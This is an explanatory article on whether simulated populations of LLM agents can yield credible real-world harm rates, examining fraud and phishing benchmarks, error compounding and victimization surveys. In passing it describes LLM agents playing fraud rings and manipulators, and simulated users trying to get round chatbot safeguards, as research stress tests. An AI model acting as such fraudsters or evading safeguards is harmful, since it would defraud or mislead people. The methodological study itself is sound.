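# Can simulated agent populations give credible estimates of real-world harm rates?

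## What a harm rate is and what a simulation would have to get right

A harm rate is the share of a defined population that suffers a defined harm in a defined period, such as the share of a country's adults who lose money to fraud in a year. Researchers usually estimate it by surveying a sample of people or by counting cases in complaints and records. Since about 2023 they have also tried simulating an artificial population with large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), exposing it to scams, phishing or misinformation, and reporting the share that comes to harm. The results vary a good deal. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives figures from 2% to 41% for its fraud simulation, MultiAgentFinancialFraudBench, depending on which language model plays the fraudsters. The procedure does not guarantee that such a figure also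 holds for real people.

The method descends from the agent-based model, a computer model in which many agents act and interact and the researcher measures results for the whole population. In a conventional agent-based model, the researcher writes the agents' rules (for example, an infected agent infects each contact with a probability of 3%) and can inspect or change any of them. An LLM agent is a large language model prompted to act as a person or other actor, often with a memory and a set of allowed actions such as posting, replying or sending money. Its prompt contains a persona, which describes the person it is to play (age, job, personality, life story). The underlying model is the language model that runs the agent, and the same persona can be used with different underlying models. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) point out in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro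 Validity Gap* that an LLM agent's rules of behaviour sit in the parameters of the underlying model, where a researcher cannot read them.

### Why simulate harm at all

Researchers cannot ethically defraud pensioners to find out how many would pay a fake tax demand. Li and Tao (2026), who criticize much current practice in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, say that simulation appeals in settings where human studies are "costly, slow, or ethically constrained". *Game of Phones* (2026) applies the same reasoning in an experiment where language models play both phone scammers and the "baiters" who waste the scammers' time, so nobody has to deceive a real victim. Its ethics statement adds that tricks that work on the baiters would probably fail on real victims, who react to psychological pressure. That is reassuring about misuse, but it is also a good reason not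 to treat the scammers' success rate in the experiment as a harm rate.

Researchers can run experiments on real people, but only up to a point. Phishing messages pose as a bank, an employer or a delivery firm to obtain passwords or money. A phishing field experiment sends harmless imitations of such emails to real people and records what they do. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports an experiment in which a company sent eight imitation emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. The company cancelled a ninth, which imitated fraud in the chief executive's name, after it caused confusion among staff. The company did not store the passwords employees entered or check whether they were correct, so the experiment stopped, as it had to, before anyone could lose anything.

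Harm rates for new threats are hard to estimate because there is little history to count. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note a "paucity of data" on harm that traces directly to AI, which makes risk models hard to check. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), considers an attack that unskilled attackers could not carry out until AI helped them. The baseline number of attackers is then zero, so the modeller has nothing to scale up and has to pick absolute values.

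Decision makers want numbers anyway. *APS* (2026), which presents a method for running very large populations of LLM agents, lists crisis response, platform governance and policy design among the areas where people want to see likely outcomes before they act. Some decisions depend on the rate itself. Murray and colleagues give the example of aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Applying a similar limit to online fraud would require an estimate of how often fraud occurs.

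### The chain from threat to loss

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) contains a well-formed question about a harm rate: among US residents exposed to online investment scams that use AI-generated video, images or voice, how many lose money per calendar year? The question specifies the population, threat, harm and period, but the data needed to answer it are lacking. The FBI's 2025 report on internet crime counted about 4,400 investment-fraud complaints that mentioned AI, which gives a partial numerator, but the denominator, the number of people exposed, is hard to observe or record.

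An exposure is one occasion on which a person meets the threat, such as a phishing email reaching their inbox. Susceptibility is the probability that an exposed person takes the harmful step, such as clicking or paying. Researchers can state a harm rate per exposure or per person, and the two can differ widely. The data of Lain and colleagues provide four valid measures of how often people fall for phishing. Employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails, and 32.1% of employees clicked at least once. They took the dangerous step after the click (submitting a password, or enabling macros in an attached document) for 4.14% of the emails, and 25.4% of employees did so at least once.

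The way from a phishing email to a loss runs through several steps, and multiplying along them gives the expected number of losses in a year:

losses = people × exposures per person × P(click) × P(submit details | click) × P(loss | details)

Here P stands for probability and the vertical bar for "given", so P(submit details | click) is the probability that someone who has clicked goes on to submit details. Take a population of 1,000,000 people with 12 exposures each per year, and probabilities of 5%, 10% and 5%:

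| Step | Assumed value | Number per year | Number if each probability is doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures | 12 per person | 12,000,000 | 12,000,000 |
| Clicks | 5% | 600,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Details submitted | 10% | 60,000 | 240,000 |
| Losses | 5% | 3,000 | 24,000 |

The 3,000 losses amount to a harm rate of 0.3% a year, if nobody loses twice. The right-hand column shows what a simulation would produce if it had the right population and exposures but doubled each of the three probabilities. The result is eight times the true figure, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Smaller errors also compound. If each probability is 20% too high, the total is 73% too high. Errors can also offset one another. If one probability is double its true value and another is half, the total is still right, so a total that matches the real figure doesn't show that the individual probabilities are correct.

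The assumed values are illustrations, and real values can be very different. Among the employees Lain and colleagues studied, 73% of clicks led to the dangerous step. Replacing 10% with 73% raises the losses in the example from 3,000 to 21,900.

The factors also have different causes. How many exposures a person gets depends on criminals, spam filters and platforms' ranking algorithms. Whether submitted details lead to a loss depends on what the thief does with them and whether a bank stops the payment. An LLM agent with a victim's persona simulates only the step in between, where the person decides whether to submit their details. Li and Tao argue more generally that who sees what is a separate mechanism that the builder of a simulation has to specify, and that the same population can behave quite differently under another recommendation algorithm or moderation policy.

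They also separate the availability of information from a person's awareness of it, which matters for phishing because an LLM agent whose prompt contains an email has, in effect, already opened it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 rounds of a phishing field experiment at a large university. In the rounds that tracked openings, staff opened about 35% of the emails, though such tracking can miss some openings. If a simulation's agents clicked at the same rate as people who had opened the email, applying that rate to every email delivered would overstate clicks by a factor of nearly three.

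P(submit details | click) has to describe the people who clicked, and they are not a random sample of the staff. If a researcher tests clicking on one set of agents and then shows the fake login page to a fresh set, the second rate will describe staff in general, because the fresh set includes agents who would not have clicked. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes a related weakness in its own models of cyberattacks, which do not yet explicitly represent how success at one step changes the odds at later steps.

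### Harm over repeated exposures

The chain counts losses. The share of people who suffer at least one takes another formula. If each exposure does harm with probability p, a person escapes one exposure with probability 1 − p, and escapes n independent exposures with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of harm at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 2% and n = 20 this is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. (Multiplying 2% by 20 gives 40%, which is too high because it counts some people more than once.)

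The formula assumes identical people and independent exposures, and real staff depart measurably from those assumptions. In the experiment of Lain and colleagues, employees clicked on 5.67% of emails. Over eight emails, the formula predicts that 37% of employees click at least once, but the actual figure was 32.1%. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, sent up to ten imitation emails to each of about 1,300 employees of a European holding company. Unsafe actions followed 5.1% of the emails. The formula predicts that about 41% of employees would take at least one unsafe action, but 35.5% did.

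The most likely reason for both shortfalls is that people differ in susceptibility. If a tenth of the population has a susceptibility of 20% and everyone else has none, the average is still 2%. After 20 exposures, nearly all of the vulnerable tenth have been harmed and nobody else has, so the share of people harmed is 9.9% rather than 33%. The number of harmful events is the same in both cases, but here they fall on fewer people.

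Hydari and colleagues studied this pattern directly. Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not. The researchers attribute most repeat clicking to stable differences between employees, but their bounds leave this uncertain. They estimate that the combined effect of the earlier click and the training page that followed it was between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, and the upper figure is about two-thirds of the raw gap.

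So a simulation needs the right spread of susceptibility as well as the right average. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), a study of scam dialogues between language models, uses a single "ordinary user" persona for every victim to reduce variance. This is sensible for comparing dialogues, but it omits the differences between people that determine how widespread harm is.

### Four kinds of claim

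External validity is the degree to which a result holds for the real people and settings that the researcher wants to describe. *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from the social science network EGAP, uses a standard definition, under which a causal relationship is externally valid if it holds when the persons, settings, treatments and outcomes change. A phishing simulation may keep the same treatment, the email, but it changes the other three: LLM agents replace people, a prompt replaces a crowded inbox, and a line of text replaces a click.

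How much this matters depends on what the researcher claims. The experiment of Lain and colleagues can serve as the target. A third of the employees saw no warning on the imitation emails and clicked 3,964 times, on about 10% of them. Another third saw a short warning and clicked 1,427 times, on a little under 4%. Someone who simulated that company in advance could have made any of four claims, each harder to support than the one before:

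1. A harm is possible: some employees will click on emails like these.
2. One condition is worse than another: employees click more often without a warning.
3. An effect has a certain size: the warning prevents 64% of clicks.
4. A rate has a certain level: without a warning, employees click on 10% of the emails.

Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to the next, so each has to be judged separately. A single run in which an agent clicks is enough to raise the possibility, provided that real people could take the same steps. The comparison needs stronger evidence, but it can tolerate large errors if they affect both conditions alike. If LLM agents clicked twice as often as employees, with and without the warning, the simulated rates would be about 20% and 7%. The ranking and the proportional effect of 64% would still be right, but the difference in percentage points would be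 twice too large. Errors in the level cannot cancel in this way because it involves only one condition.

This assumes that the errors cancel. If the agents heed warnings more than employees do, the estimated size of the effect will be wrong, and if they ignore warnings altogether, the ranking will be unreliable too.

Reviewers of the field set roughly the same limits on how such simulations should be used. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends them for generating hypotheses and for pre-tests, with field experiments still to follow. Taillandier and colleagues accept LLM agents for games and training and, conditionally, for exploring ideas. They restrict causal explanation to hybrids in which an explicit agent-based model surrounds the language model. They call precise numerical prediction from an unconstrained language model "methodologically unsupported", but leave open whether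 the limit is permanent or belongs to current models. These are judgements about method, and measurements could overturn them.

The order of difficulty also holds only if nobody has calibrated the simulation to the known rate. Calibration means setting a model's parameters so that its output matches observed data. A researcher who already knows that employees click on 10% of emails can adjust the agents until they do the same. The level is then right by construction for that company and those emails, but the effect of a warning is as uncertain as before.

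## How a simulation of LLM agents produces a harm rate

MultiAgentFinancialFraudBench is a good example because Ren and colleagues publish its prompts, settings and results in enough detail to trace how the simulation produces its share of defrauded people. They built it on OASIS, an existing social media simulator in which LLM agents post, comment and follow one another, and added private messages and a way to send money.

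### The simulated platform

The main experiments use 110 agents: 100 ordinary users and 10 members of a fraud ring. Each ordinary user gets a gender, an age drawn uniformly from 18 to 65, and scores for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). This means 20-year-olds are as common as 60-year-olds, and nobody is over 65. One language model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, plays all 100 ordinary users, which limits how much they can differ. The fraudsters run on whichever model is being tested. Their shared goal is to get as many users as possible to transfer money, and they can coordinate in private.

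Each run starts with 140 fraudulent posts, which the fraudsters publish as their own. Ren and colleagues had a language model write the posts from a Stanford classification of fraud, and balanced the collection so that each of 28 types contributes 100 posts. The collection covers the types well, but it does not match the mix of frauds that people encounter. For example, seven of the 28 types concern prizes and grants, so a quarter of the posts do too, regardless of how common such frauds are in reality.

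In each time step of a run, a recommender system picks posts for every agent, favouring those that match the agent's interests, are recent, or come from accounts with many followers. The agent reads the posts and any private messages, consults its memory and chooses from a list of actions: do nothing, like, comment, follow, send a message, click a link, hand over personal information or transfer money. Because the prompt includes this list at every step, it keeps reminding every agent that it can send money to another user. Ordinary social media does not do this. The prompt also tells agents that most of the time they just want to look at a post, so its wording influences how active they are.

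The researchers also largely chose how exposed users are to fraudsters in this simulation. A random network links any two agents with a probability of 10%, which gives each about 11 connections. Every agent acts at every step, so none is ever offline. The researchers include one fraudster for every ten users, which they call "a reasonable minority". They test other ratios, but they do not derive the ratio from data on a real platform.

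### Two measures of fraud

Ren and colleagues report two rates:

R_pop = ordinary agents defrauded / all ordinary agents

R_conv = private conversations that lead to successful fraud / all private conversations between a fraudster and an ordinary agent

R_pop has the form of a harm rate per person. R_conv is closer to susceptibility, with one conversation as the exposure. When the model DeepSeek-V3 plays the fraudsters, R_conv is 45.8% and R_pop is 11%. When DeepSeek-R1 plays them, R_conv is 60.2% and R_pop is 41%.

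It is tempting to conclude that R1 is simply the more persuasive fraudster. But the paper also counts how many fraudsters contacted each ordinary agent in private, and these counts make it possible to separate reach from persuasion. They imply that V3's ring contacted 16 of the 100 users and R1's ring contacted 75. Assuming that every victim had a private conversation first, the two rates break down as follows:

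| Fraudsters' model | Users contacted | Of these, defrauded | R_pop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 69% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 55% | 41% |

On this reading, R1's ring found nearly four times as many victims because it reached nearly five times as many people, not because it succeeded with a larger share of them. The share looks larger in R_conv because that metric counts conversations, and several members of R1's ring often approached the same user. Ren and colleagues partly explain R1's reach. R1's agents posted and commented far more than most, and the recommender favours recent activity, so their posts kept reappearing.

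The assumption behind the table does not hold for six of the weaker fraudster models. Their R_conv is 0% but their R_pop is between 2% and 4%, so a few users lost money although no private conversation led to fraud. The paper describes the transfer as happening in private chats and does not explain these cases.

R_pop also doesn't cover a defined period, because the length of a time step isn't stated. The rate rises as the run goes on, and in one experiment with V3 it was 13% after 50 steps and 18% after 100. Those 100 steps would be about four days if a step is an hour, or about three months if it is a day. Fraud surveys usually cover a year, and converting R_pop to an annual rate requires deciding how long a step is.

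Conversation length matters in the same way. With R1 as the fraudster, R_conv was 10.8% for exchanges limited to 5 rounds and 60.2% at 40 rounds. How long a real person would keep talking to a stranger who wants money has to be measured, but the simulation relies on the behavior of the model playing the victim.

### What moves the rate

Ren and colleagues varied many parts of the simulation, and R_pop responded to nearly all of them:

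| What changed | Settings compared | R_pop |
|---|---|---|
| Model playing the fraudsters | Lowest (several models) and highest (DeepSeek-R1) | 2%, 41% |
| Model playing the ordinary users | Qwen-2.5-32B, Qwen-2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 | 11%, 4%, 1% |
| Ordinary users per 10 fraudsters | 100, 200, 500 | 12%, 7.5%, 1.4% |
| Private coordination among fraudsters | With, without | 41%, 17% |
| Warnings on fraudulent posts and chats | Without, with | 15%, 10% |
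| Removal of accounts that a monitor flags | Without, with | 15%, 3% |

The second row is the most troubling for anyone who wants a harm rate. The rate falls by a factor of eleven when only the model behind the ordinary users changes, while the fraudsters, the kinds of persona and the platform stay the same. Ren and colleagues conclude that stronger models resist fraud better. That is useful to know about AI agents that might one day run people's accounts, which the paper also discusses, but it doesn't help to decide which of the three models resembles people. If the pattern holds for newer models, the same simulation will produce a lower fraud rate with every generation, even if real people remain as easy to defraud.

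Changing the ratio lowers the rate mostly through dilution, since the same ten fraudsters face more people. The ring defrauded 12 of 100 people, 15 of 200 and 7 of 500. If it had defrauded 12 each time, the rate would still have fallen from 12% to 6% and then 2.4%. When Ren and colleagues multiplied both groups by ten and kept the ratio, the rate after 100 steps hardly changed (16.5% instead of 18%). Applying the result to a real platform therefore requires knowing what share of its accounts are fraudulent and how many people each one reaches, which fraudsters have reason to hide.

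The benchmark is mainly useful for comparing models, whose rates range from 2% to 41%. Ren and colleagues define a model's "safety score" as 1 − R_pop, which makes R_pop a property of the model that plays the fraudsters. This supports a ranking in which R1 did more damage than GPT-4o, which defrauded 4% of users under identical conditions. The ranking doesn't require 41% to be the right figure for any human population, but it could change with other victims, since the main comparison uses only one model to play them.

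### How much of the rate is chance

Ren and colleagues report four values for the same pairing of V3 as the fraudsters and Qwen-2.5-32B as 100 ordinary users: 11% in the main results, 12% in the experiment on ratios, 15% in the experiments on warnings and removals, and 18% in the longer run. They set the models' temperature to 0, which makes a model pick the most probable next word and should make runs repeatable. The runs may have differed in length or in some other setting that the paper does not mention. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 have a similar discrepancy, with an R_pop of 17% in the main results and a safety score in the appendix that implies 11%.

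Chance could account for differences of this size. For 11 victims among 100 agents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 19% (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions). All four values for the V3 pairing lie inside it. The interval for 4 of 100 runs from about 2% to 10%, so chance could also explain the difference between the two Qwen models as victims. The 41% for R1, with an interval from 32% to 51%, is clearly higher than the results for most other models.

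Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The formula treats the 100 agents as independent, but they face the same ten fraudsters, see many of the same posts and can warn one another. In the extreme case, a whole run counts as a single observation, and measuring the variation requires many runs. Ren and colleagues report R_pop without intervals or a spread between runs.

In one experiment, warnings lowered R_pop from 15% to 10% but raised R_conv from 45.8% to 50%. Ren and colleagues interpret the rise as a "dangerous signal" that the fraudsters adapt to warnings. Their counts of private contacts imply that V3's ring held 24 conversations, so 11 successes would give 45.8% and 12 would give 50%. If the number of conversations was similar with warnings, one extra success explains the rise.

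A larger population would reduce this kind of error. With 1,000 ordinary agents, the interval around 16.5% would be about 14% to 19%, if we again treat the agents as independent. Adding agents would not correct the error that arises when the model behaves differently from the real population.

Only data on people could show which model is the right one, and the paper has none. Its main text compares simulated conditions with one another. According to a summary of the appendix, it includes "comparisons between simulated and real-world fraud scenarios", but the relevant section contains only examples from the simulation. The paper therefore provides no evidence on whether 11% is too high or too low for people on a real platform.

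### How interaction enlarges small errors

If a simulated person is slightly too trusting, an isolated decision is wrong by that amount. On a simulated platform, other agents also see and respond to the decision, so the error can feed back into later decisions.

A simple case shows how fast this grows. Suppose that each person who sees a scam post causes, by sharing it, an average of 0.8 further people to see it. Each of those causes another 0.8, and so on, so one initial view leads to

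1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 views in total.

If simulated agents share 10% too readily, 0.8 becomes 0.88 and the total becomes 1 / (1 − 0.88), or about 8.3. An error of 10% in one habit has raised exposure by 67%. (The numbers are invented, and the sum stays finite only while each viewer leads to fewer than one more.)

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for this sort of amplification in experiments in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. In one experiment, they had two LLM agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and repeated each condition 30 times. In each round, both agents chose whether to cooperate or defect. They got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0.

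Both agents had the persona of a strategic player who wants to maximize their own payoff. The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and tried to keep the meaning the same. With GPT-5.2, agents given the bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents given the paragraph.

The effect also depended on the model. The same comparison gave a gap of about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who had tested only DeepSeek-V3.2 would have concluded that layout has little effect. Describing the game in moral terms also raised cooperation, but by less than changing the layout did. Changing how the agents saw the history of play had little effect.

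In a repeated game, each player responds to the other's last move, so a slight inclination to defect can quickly end cooperation. A 76-point shift is therefore not a typical error for a fraud simulation. The second experiment, which is closer to a social network, found smaller effects. A hundred agents with fixed views on AI regulation posted and replied for 15 rounds, and Ye and colleagues measured the share of interaction between agents on the same side. Showing each agent ten posts instead of five raised that share from 54.2% to 56.8%. Changing how often agents were active, or how much they remembered, made no significant difference.

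Ye and colleagues also distinguish changes that should affect a simulation's results from changes that should not. Real platforms differ in feed length, so a simulation that responds to it may be working as it should. Describing a persona in a table does not change the persona's character, so a response to layout is an artefact. In MultiAgentFinancialFraudBench, the effect of the ratio of fraudsters to users passes this test, because a platform with fewer fraudsters should have less fraud. The effect of which model plays the victims fails it, because the choice of model corresponds to nothing in the population. Ren and colleagues did not test the layout or wording of the personas, so their effect on R_pop is unknown.

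Ye and colleagues accept that every empirical method is sensitive to researchers' choices, but they argue that other fields have developed routine checks for this, while LLM simulation mostly has not. They want stronger claims to face stricter checks, with the strictest for simulations meant to guide policy. That seems right, but a robustness check can only rule out a rate, not confirm it. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 cooperated about equally often whether its persona was written as prose or as a list, which does not show that it cooperates as often as people do. Ye and colleagues rank a simulated result that passes their checks above one that fails, but allow that it may still be weaker than evidence from human subjects.

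### When simulated people write

A phishing simulation needs a stream of ordinary emails for the phishing emails to hide in. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM agents produce such a stream, using two collections of real emails. One comes from 149 employees of the energy company Enron, and the other from 1,104 participants in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Each agent received a persona based on one person's emails, along with some of that person's recent correspondence. The agents then simulated eight days of email, which the researchers compared with the emails people actually sent on those days.

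This is a much stronger test than a comparison between simulated conditions, although it concerns the pattern of communication and not harm. (The Enron emails have also been public for two decades, so the underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, may have met them in training.)

At first, Miao and colleagues activated each agent every three hours to reply, start a new exchange or do nothing. As the days passed, the agents started fewer and fewer exchanges, until activity had almost stopped. Giving them longer histories and richer personas did not solve the problem. The share of links in which both people wrote to each other was further from the real share than it was in a randomly rewired network.

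Miao and colleagues think earlier simulations hid this weakness because they kept giving the agents something to do, such as a task or a feed of recommended posts. MultiAgentFinancialFraudBench also does this. It seeds the platform with posts, uses a recommender and requires every agent to act at every step, so its level of activity is weak evidence of how active real users would be.

As a first fix, Miao and colleagues added event triggers. They had 10% of the people in the network send their real historical emails at the original times, which gave the other agents meetings, deadlines and questions to respond to. The agents kept emailing each other, but now they wrote too much. Miao and colleagues suspect the cause is the training that makes language models helpful and talkative, though they did not test this.

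They then changed the timing, using a Hawkes process, a statistical model of events that come in bursts. In the version they settled on, the rate at which person i becomes active at time t is

λ_i(t) = μ_i(t) + Σ α_i β e^(−β(t − t_k))

The first term, μ_i(t), is the person's usual rate for that hour of the week, which is high on a Tuesday morning and low on a Sunday night. The sum raises the rate after each earlier moment t_k at which the same person was active. Each increase is largest immediately after t_k and fades at a speed set by β. The parameter α_i is the average number of further bouts of activity that one bout directly sets off. Someone who has just sent an email is therefore likely to send another soon, and then gradually returns to their usual rate.

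If the usual rate is 0.2 bouts an hour, α is 0.5 and β is 1 per hour, the rate jumps to 0.7 just after a bout, falls to about 0.38 an hour later, and is almost back to normal after three hours. Miao and colleagues estimated the usual rates and the values of α from each person's past emails, and set β from the typical gap between emails. The Hawkes process provides a suggested time for an agent's next mailbox check, and the language model determines the content and recipients of its emails.

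They compared this with three other timing rules on the Enron emails. The figures are errors against the real network, so lower is better:

| Timing rule | Daily rhythm | Weekend activity | Two-way links |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents at fixed intervals | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Language model picks its next check | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Random draw from the person's usual hours | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
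| Hawkes process | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Li and Tao argued in general terms that scheduling can dominate the results of a social simulation, and the table supports their claim for this network. Changing the timing reduces the error in two-way links by almost two-thirds, even though the prompts that govern what agents write stay essentially the same.

The repair is partial, and much of it comes from the statistics. A plain Hawkes process with no language model matched the real daily and weekly rhythms, and most measures of the network's overall shape, more closely than the full system did. The LLM agents were better at short sequences, such as who answers whom within a few hours. The method also needs a log of the organization's past emails, so it amounts to calibration. A researcher can use it to estimate how often Enron's employees would encounter an ordinary email only because data on their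 past emails already exist.

### Recipients who expect phishing

Miao and colleagues then used the repaired network to simulate phishing. Some agents sent phishing emails from colleagues' accounts, and others received them mixed in with legitimate emails, at a rate of 8 for every 100 legitimate ones. The recipient had to either mark the email as phishing, ignore it, download the attachment or click the link.

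To represent the caution of real users, Miao and colleagues prompt recipients to take "particular care" to avoid phishing. The prompt also warns that the sender's account might be compromised, and that clicking or downloading will leak information if the email is phishing. But an employee opening a colleague's email has had no such briefing, and there is no way to tell how much it lowers the click rate. Removing the briefing would not produce a human click rate either, because the rate would then depend on how suspicious the model is by default.

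Despite the briefing, the simulated recipients missed between 21% and 75% of the phishing emails, depending on the type of attack. In Lain and colleagues' field experiment, employees who saw no warning clicked on about 10%. The emails were too different for a direct comparison, since Miao and colleagues' attackers wrote from inside the company and in most cases could draw on earlier correspondence. Still, treating the simulated rates as human click rates would imply that people on high alert fall for phishing two to seven times as often as unsuspecting employees. Miao and colleagues mainly use the recipients to compare attacks with one another, which is a less demanding use.

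### What other risk simulations compared themselves with

The comparisons were modest when this work began. In *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation*, Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2024) combined Concordia, a software library for simulating the daily life of LLM agents, with a working server of the social network Mastodon. They staged a mayoral election in a fictitious town and asked the agents at every half-hour step how they would vote. In one condition, a single agent tried to win votes for a candidate dishonestly.

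Puelma Touzel and colleagues compared runs containing a manipulator agent with a control run that had none. Among 20 agents, the manipulator seemed to erase the opposing candidate's lead within a few steps. Among 100 agents it made little difference, which the researchers attributed to dilution. But the lead also disappeared in the control run, though more slowly, and with only one run per condition it is hard to separate the manipulator's influence from ordinary drift. The researchers present the elections as a demonstration of the system and say that simulations "cannot be perfect reflections of reality" and need to be used alongside real-world evidence.

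Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HEV Generative Sandbox*, come closer to a formula for a harm rate. Their framework takes its name from hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and it estimates how often a chatbot will produce harmful content in a field such as medicine or law:

frequency of harm = average of (contact frequency × probability of action × vulnerability)

Contact frequency is how often a risky situation comes up in that field. The probability of action covers what the user asks and how the chatbot replies, and vulnerability is the probability that the reply is harmful. One LLM agent invents situations based on texts in the field, another plays the user, and a third judges the chatbot's replies. The four types of simulated user range from one who works with every safeguard in place to one who tries to get round them.

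Here "harm" means a harmful reply. The formula does not include whether anyone believes the reply, acts on it and suffers as a result, so it does not give a harm rate for people, even though its factors resemble the steps from exposure to loss. The main results compare simulated conditions with each other. Legal questions carried 2.97 times the risk of encyclopedic ones, and adversarial users raised the total risk to 4.3 times that of the safest type of user.

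Turning such ratios into an overall harm rate requires knowing how common each type of user is, because the formula weights each type by its share of all users. If adversarial users carry 4.3 times the risk of the safest type, and everyone else is of the safest type, the average risk is only about 3% higher when adversarial users make up 1% of the population than when there are none. When they make up 30%, the average is almost twice as high. The simulation can estimate the risk for each type, but the shares have to come from a count of real users.

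## What victimization surveys measure, and whether a simulated rate can be compared with them

A victimization survey asks a sample of the population whether they were victims of crime, including crimes they never reported. For fraud, these surveys are the closest thing to a measured harm rate, so they are the obvious check on a simulated one. But results from official surveys differ widely. When two US agencies surveyed adults about fraud in 2017, one found that 1.25% had been victims within a year, and the other found 15.9%.

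### How a survey produces a rate

The lower figure comes from *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021), a report by the Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS), part of the US Department of Justice. From October to December 2017, interviewers asked about fraud at the end of the National Crime Victimization Survey, which covers a representative sample of US households. About 51,200 of 66,200 eligible adults answered, so each respondent represents roughly 4,800 people. After allowing for households and individuals who never took part in the main survey, the response rate was 57.6%. The bureau checked whether the missing people had distorted the fraud rate and found no evidence that they had.

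Interviewers began with screening questions on seven types of fraud. For purchases, they asked whether the person had paid for something that never arrived "or that turned out to be a SCAM". If so, they asked whether the seller had returned all the money without a claim or legal action, and the person counted as a victim only if the seller had not. The questions covered the 12 months before the interview, so someone interviewed in October 2017 answered for October 2016 to September 2017.

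The resulting 1.25% has a 95% confidence interval from 1.13% to 1.36%. It is a share of people, so someone defrauded three times counts once. The headline figure for England and Wales counts incidents instead. In October 2026, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimated 4.5 million incidents of fraud, based on face-to-face interviews between July 2025 and June 2026. With about 49 million people aged 16 and over, that is about 9 incidents per 100 people. The share of people defrauded must be lower, because some people were defrauded more than once.

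### Why official rates differ so much

These are the latest figures from five official surveys, all of which ask about a 12-month period. The Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) figures are old, but its *Supplemental Fraud Survey (SFS)* page still lists 2017 as the latest year with data.

| Survey | Population | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BJS, 2017 | US, 18 and over | Paid through deception and did not get the money back | 1.25% |
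| US Federal Trade Commission, 2017 | US adults | Any of a list of specific frauds, including some unauthorized billing | 15.9% |
| Australian Bureau of Statistics, 2024–25 | Australia, 15 and over | Responded to a scam, with or without a loss | 2.7% |
| Australian Institute of Criminology, 2025 | Australians online, 18 and over | In most cases, paid or gave sensitive information to an online scammer | 11.4% |
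| ONS, year to June 2026 | England and Wales, 16 and over | Fraud of any kind, including misuse of cards, with or without a loss | About 9 incidents per 100 people |

Card fraud explains part of the spread. In England and Wales, 2.8 million of the 4.5 million incidents were bank and credit account fraud, in which criminals usually obtain or use someone's payment details and may never speak to the victim. Without these incidents, the figure falls to between 3 and 4 per 100 people. BJS covers such cases in a separate survey of identity theft. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *1 in 7 Australians experienced personal fraud* (2026) reports that about 10% of people in Australia experienced card fraud, which the 2.7% figure for scams excludes. A simulation in which fraudsters talk users into sending money should be compared with a figure that excludes card fraud.

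Neither of the two American surveys asks about identity theft, so card fraud cannot explain the gap between them. The 15.9% figure comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) had expected to find a rate of about 12%, and commissioned the research institute RTI to investigate why its result was lower. *Assessing the Quality of the National Crime Victimization Survey Supplemental Fraud Survey* (Langton, Krebs and colleagues, 2023) compared the BJS figure with 14 other sources, whose rates ranged from under 0.1% to 21%.

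The FTC's 2011 survey implied 4.1 million victims of employment fraud and the BJS survey about 150,000, partly because they worded their questions differently. BJS asked whether people had paid to get a job or business opportunity, had been tricked or lied to, and had not got all their money back. The FTC asked whether they had paid for a business opportunity and earned less than half of what they had been led to expect. Someone who bought a bad franchise, or put little work into a good one, could answer yes to the FTC's question without having been defrauded.

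The order of the questions may also matter. BJS interviewers asked about a broad category, such as products and services, and went into detail only if the answer was yes. The FTC asked about specific experiences, such as paying someone to remove true but negative information from a credit record, and then added up the victims. Specific questions can remind people of incidents that a broad question would miss, but a long list also gives them more chances to say yes by mistake.

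Changing how strictly the BJS survey counts fraud makes much less difference. Morgan gives rates under five definitions. The loosest includes everyone who said yes to an initial screening question and yields 1.60%. The strictest requires, for some types of fraud, that victims had tried to recover their money and saw no chance of getting it back, and it yields 0.78%. So most of the gap with the FTC estimate must come from the questions, the setting or the people who answered. Langton and colleagues could not determine how much each contributed and recommend experiments that vary the survey's design.

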